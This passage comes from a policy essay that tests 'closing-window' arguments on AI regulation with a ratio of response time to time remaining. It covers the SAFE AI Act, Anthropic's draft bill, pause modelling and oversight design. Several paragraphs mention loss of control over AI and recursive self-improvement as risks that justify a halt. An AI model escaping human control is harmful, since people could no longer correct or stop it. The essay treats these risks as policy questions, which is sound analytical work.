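Lenton's ratio of reaction time to intervention time can show whether a law such as the SAFE AI Act would arrive in time. The Act's bipartisan sponsors announced an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft existed by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank the draft with the MONITOR Act as the most comprehensive AI legislation so far. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment.

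If only 12 months remain in which the law could prevent the harm, the ratio of time needed to time left is 18 / 12 = 1.5, and the law comes too late. If 36 months remain, the ratio is 0.5, and Congress has 18 months to spare for hearings, expert evidence and amendments. A real deadline can be a good reason to start work on a bill today without being a reason to skip those steps.

Suppose that proper scrutiny of the bill would take nine months, so that the whole response takes 27:

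| Time left | Ratio with scrutiny | Ratio without scrutiny | Effect of skipping scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.25 | 1.5 | None: the law is late either way |
| 24 months | 1.13 | 0.75 | The law arrives in time |
| 36 months | 0.75 | 0.5 | None: the law is in time either way |

Skipping scrutiny determines whether the new regulator is ready in time only if between 18 and 27 months remain, and even then Congress could save nine months in other ways. It could pay for the regulator to hire staff while debating the regulator's powers, and bring forward the parts that need little preparation. If a duty to report incidents took three months to set up, that would be only a quarter of the remaining time with a year left.

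Nobody knows how many months remain, so legislators have to plan for several possibilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends measures that are useful in every scenario and timing that varies by policy area. It also concedes that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A law that would come too late under those forecasts is still worth passing, because the longer ones may be right.

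The ratio applies to pauses as well. In Gan's scenario, the leading country can delay development by 12 months before a rival catches up. To keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5 per cent a month, a pause that moved only the capability researchers' computing power to safety would need to last about 17 months, or 35 if early safety research is less productive and its results go partly out of date. The ratios are 1.4 and 3, so the rival would catch up before the pause ended. Gan finds another plan that meets both limits. Developers put all their computing power into safety for a year, then resume capability research with a smaller share of a growing supply and keep using the rest for safety. If safety research is about two-thirds as productive as Gan's central assumption, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But the company would provide no AI services to customers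 for 30 months, which no company is likely to accept voluntarily.

### The five claims

The table applies the six questions to the five closing-window arguments about AI. "Disputed" marks the points on which informed people disagree.

| Question | A rival will win | Superintelligence is imminent | Careful developers must be first | Delay costs lives | Development must stop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
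| Proposed act | Cut rules and build faster | Pass safeguards quickly | Race to the frontier | Build and release without delay | Halt development or ban superintelligence |
| Likely and large harm? | Lost markets: yes. Lasting domination: disputed | Large. Likelihood disputed | Disputed: depends how much worse a rival would be | Yes, though AI would prevent only some deaths | Largest of all. Likelihood disputed, from very low to above 90% |
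| Independent evidence for the deadline? | Yes for a gap of months, no for a point of no return | Partly: METR's findings, based on Anthropic's data | Little: developers judge their own rivals | No deadline: the loss is continuous | Partly for the pace, none for the last safe moment |
| Works in time? | Disputed: only if a short lead grows | Yes for reporting rules, doubtful for a new regulator | Doubtful: leads last months, and safety may need years | Partly: cures still need trials | Only if nearly all leading developers comply |
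| Would alternatives fail? | No: export controls and agreements could help | Disputed: some prefer defences to limits on developers | No: outside evaluators and binding rules could help | No: faster trials and wider access could help | Disputed: pacing may be enough |
| Can people undo it? | Rules can return, but control over AI may not | Mostly: legislatures can repeal laws | No: rivals keep what they copy | Not if developers lose control | A short pause, mostly. A worldwide ban: disputed |
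| Cause out of the claimant's hands? | Partly: China sets its own pace, but race talk may add to it | Yes for legislators, no for developers | Partly: one developer can't end the race but can stop adding to it | Yes | Yes for outside campaigners |
| Verdict | Good reason to protect a lead, poor reason to drop safety rules | Good reason for quick, reversible safeguards | Weak reason to hurry | Good reason to keep delays short and useful, poor reason to skip tests | Good reason to prepare a halt now. A ban depends on the disputed risk |

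The claim that delay leads to deaths is about the loss from waiting, not a closing window. Each month of delay means that some patients miss a cure, but there is no month after which AI can no longer help anyone. This is the same kind of loss as the 10 that the town gives up by releasing a safe insect a year late. Every calculation about a pause should include this loss, and people who propose a pause should state it.

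The argument that careful developers must be first is the least warranted. Its best evidence is the head start that Mythos gave defenders, which came from a company using its lead to hold a model back. That is a reason for other leading companies to do the same, but a much weaker reason for another company to join the race.

A single forecast could change the first and last columns. Someone convinced that recursive self-improvement will soon turn a three-month lead into a permanent one should take the race far more seriously. But on the same forecast, AI that people may be unable to control would also arrive sooner, which strengthens the case for stopping. Which argument should prevail depends on whether the leader could control what it built.

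The second column does best partly because its demand is the smallest. "Pass safeguards quickly" covers incident reports and evaluators, which are cheap and easy to repeal. If the same forecast came with a demand that Congress give one official power over every data centre, the answers to the fourth and fifth questions would be much worse.

### Would a strict test always come too late?

The most serious objection to a test like this is that a danger might pass it only once it is too late to act. This is the evidence dilemma again, and it would defeat a test that required proof.

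A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress comes close to such a test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The numbers are usefully clear. Requiring the risk to be imminent may work for a release, which an order can stop in a day, but it won't work for a danger that develops inside a company before any release, or one that needs defences which take months to build. If the harm is a week away and the response takes a month, the ratio of response time to time remaining is already above 4.

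The six questions don't require certainty, and how much confidence people need depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the insect example, a 7 per cent chance that the window will close is enough to justify acting when the loss from a mistake is 100. Governments can therefore pay for evaluators or work on verifying treaties while the evidence is still thin. They need much more evidence before they abolish safety rules or impose a ban that nobody could lift. They can also start answering the questions before anyone demands a decision, mostly by paying for independent evidence.

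Gan's model gives the objection some support, because a pause cannot undo a risk that people have already run. In one version, with a risk ceiling of about 15 per cent a month, a year's pause succeeds only if it begins between 13.5 and 15.8 months after AI can fully automate software engineering. A later pause begins after the risk has passed the ceiling. But acting sooner is not always safer, because safety research done during an earlier pause is less productive and partly goes out of date, so that pause fails too. The real window, if there is one, will fall on other dates, but a government with only ten weeks to begin a pause would need to have designed it beforehand.

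People who follow the six questions will still miss some real dangers. They will sometimes wait when a harm is coming without warning and only an irreversible act could prevent it. If the weed has a 30 per cent chance of escaping, waiting is on average worth about 20 more than acting, but the town will still lose 100 three times in ten.

A looser test would do more harm, because anyone can claim that the window will close before the evidence arrives. A government that accepts this claim from people who want to ban superintelligence has no good reason to refuse it from people who want to abolish safety tests, and it can't do what both groups want.

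### Speed without a blank cheque

Governments sometimes do have to act before they know enough. They can then limit how far a mistake goes and how long it lasts.

Agreeing on triggers in advance lets people deliberate while nobody is in a hurry. But if a measure takes 18 months to start, the signal for starting it must appear more than 18 months before the harm. Casualty counts would come too late, so tests of what models can do are a better signal. Outsiders also need to be able to check the signal, which was hard to do with Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

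A weak trigger may be worse than none. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also makes a closing-window claim, that the draft could "slam" the policy window shut by forestalling stronger laws. Congress can amend a law, so the window would not shut for good, but legislators who believe they have dealt with a subject may not return to it soon.

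A regulator could also set a speed limit that changes with the evidence. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who caps how much a company may scale up a technology in each period, adjusting the cap as people learn from using the technology and from the passage of time. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however much it ignores harm to others. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The result is attractive for supporters of pacing, but the model has only one company, no foreign rival and perfect enforcement of the cap.

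Expiry dates make supporters of an exceptional measure argue for it again with newer evidence. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is a long time in AI, but much shorter than the ten-year moratorium of 2025. By December, as Hashim and colleagues note, none of the three main federal bills overrode stronger state laws.

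An expiry date works better for an emergency power than for a pause. Companies keep acquiring chips during a pause, so if it ends on a fixed day, development could restart much faster than before. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause very rapid progress once the agreement ended. A pause should therefore end in steps, with a limit on the speed of development afterward.

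Someone other than the claimant should decide whether the emergency is real and have the power to act on that decision. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for federal oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas under Anthropic's plan, modelled on aviation safety, the government could block or reverse deployments that failed testing. Anthropic's October draft set a higher bar by requiring imminent harm. An evaluator without such power can still embarrass a company, as METR has done, but that may not work fast enough when a dangerous model is days from release. Developers also need a court to appeal to, because an evaluator that can block deployments can make mistakes or favour one company.

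Finally, a government can act first and hold the review afterwards, as long as the reviewers can still change something. This works well for a temporary hold on a model. Officials could stop a release for 30 days and publish their reasons, and the hold would lapse unless a judge renewed it. If the officials were wrong, the company would have lost a month. Acting first works badly for publishing a model's weights or approving a training run that might produce an uncontrollable AI, because a later review can't reverse either one. Those decisions need to be reviewed beforehand, however short the deadline. When the review does come afterwards, someone needs to collect evidence in the meantime, or the reviewers will have only the claimant's own figures.
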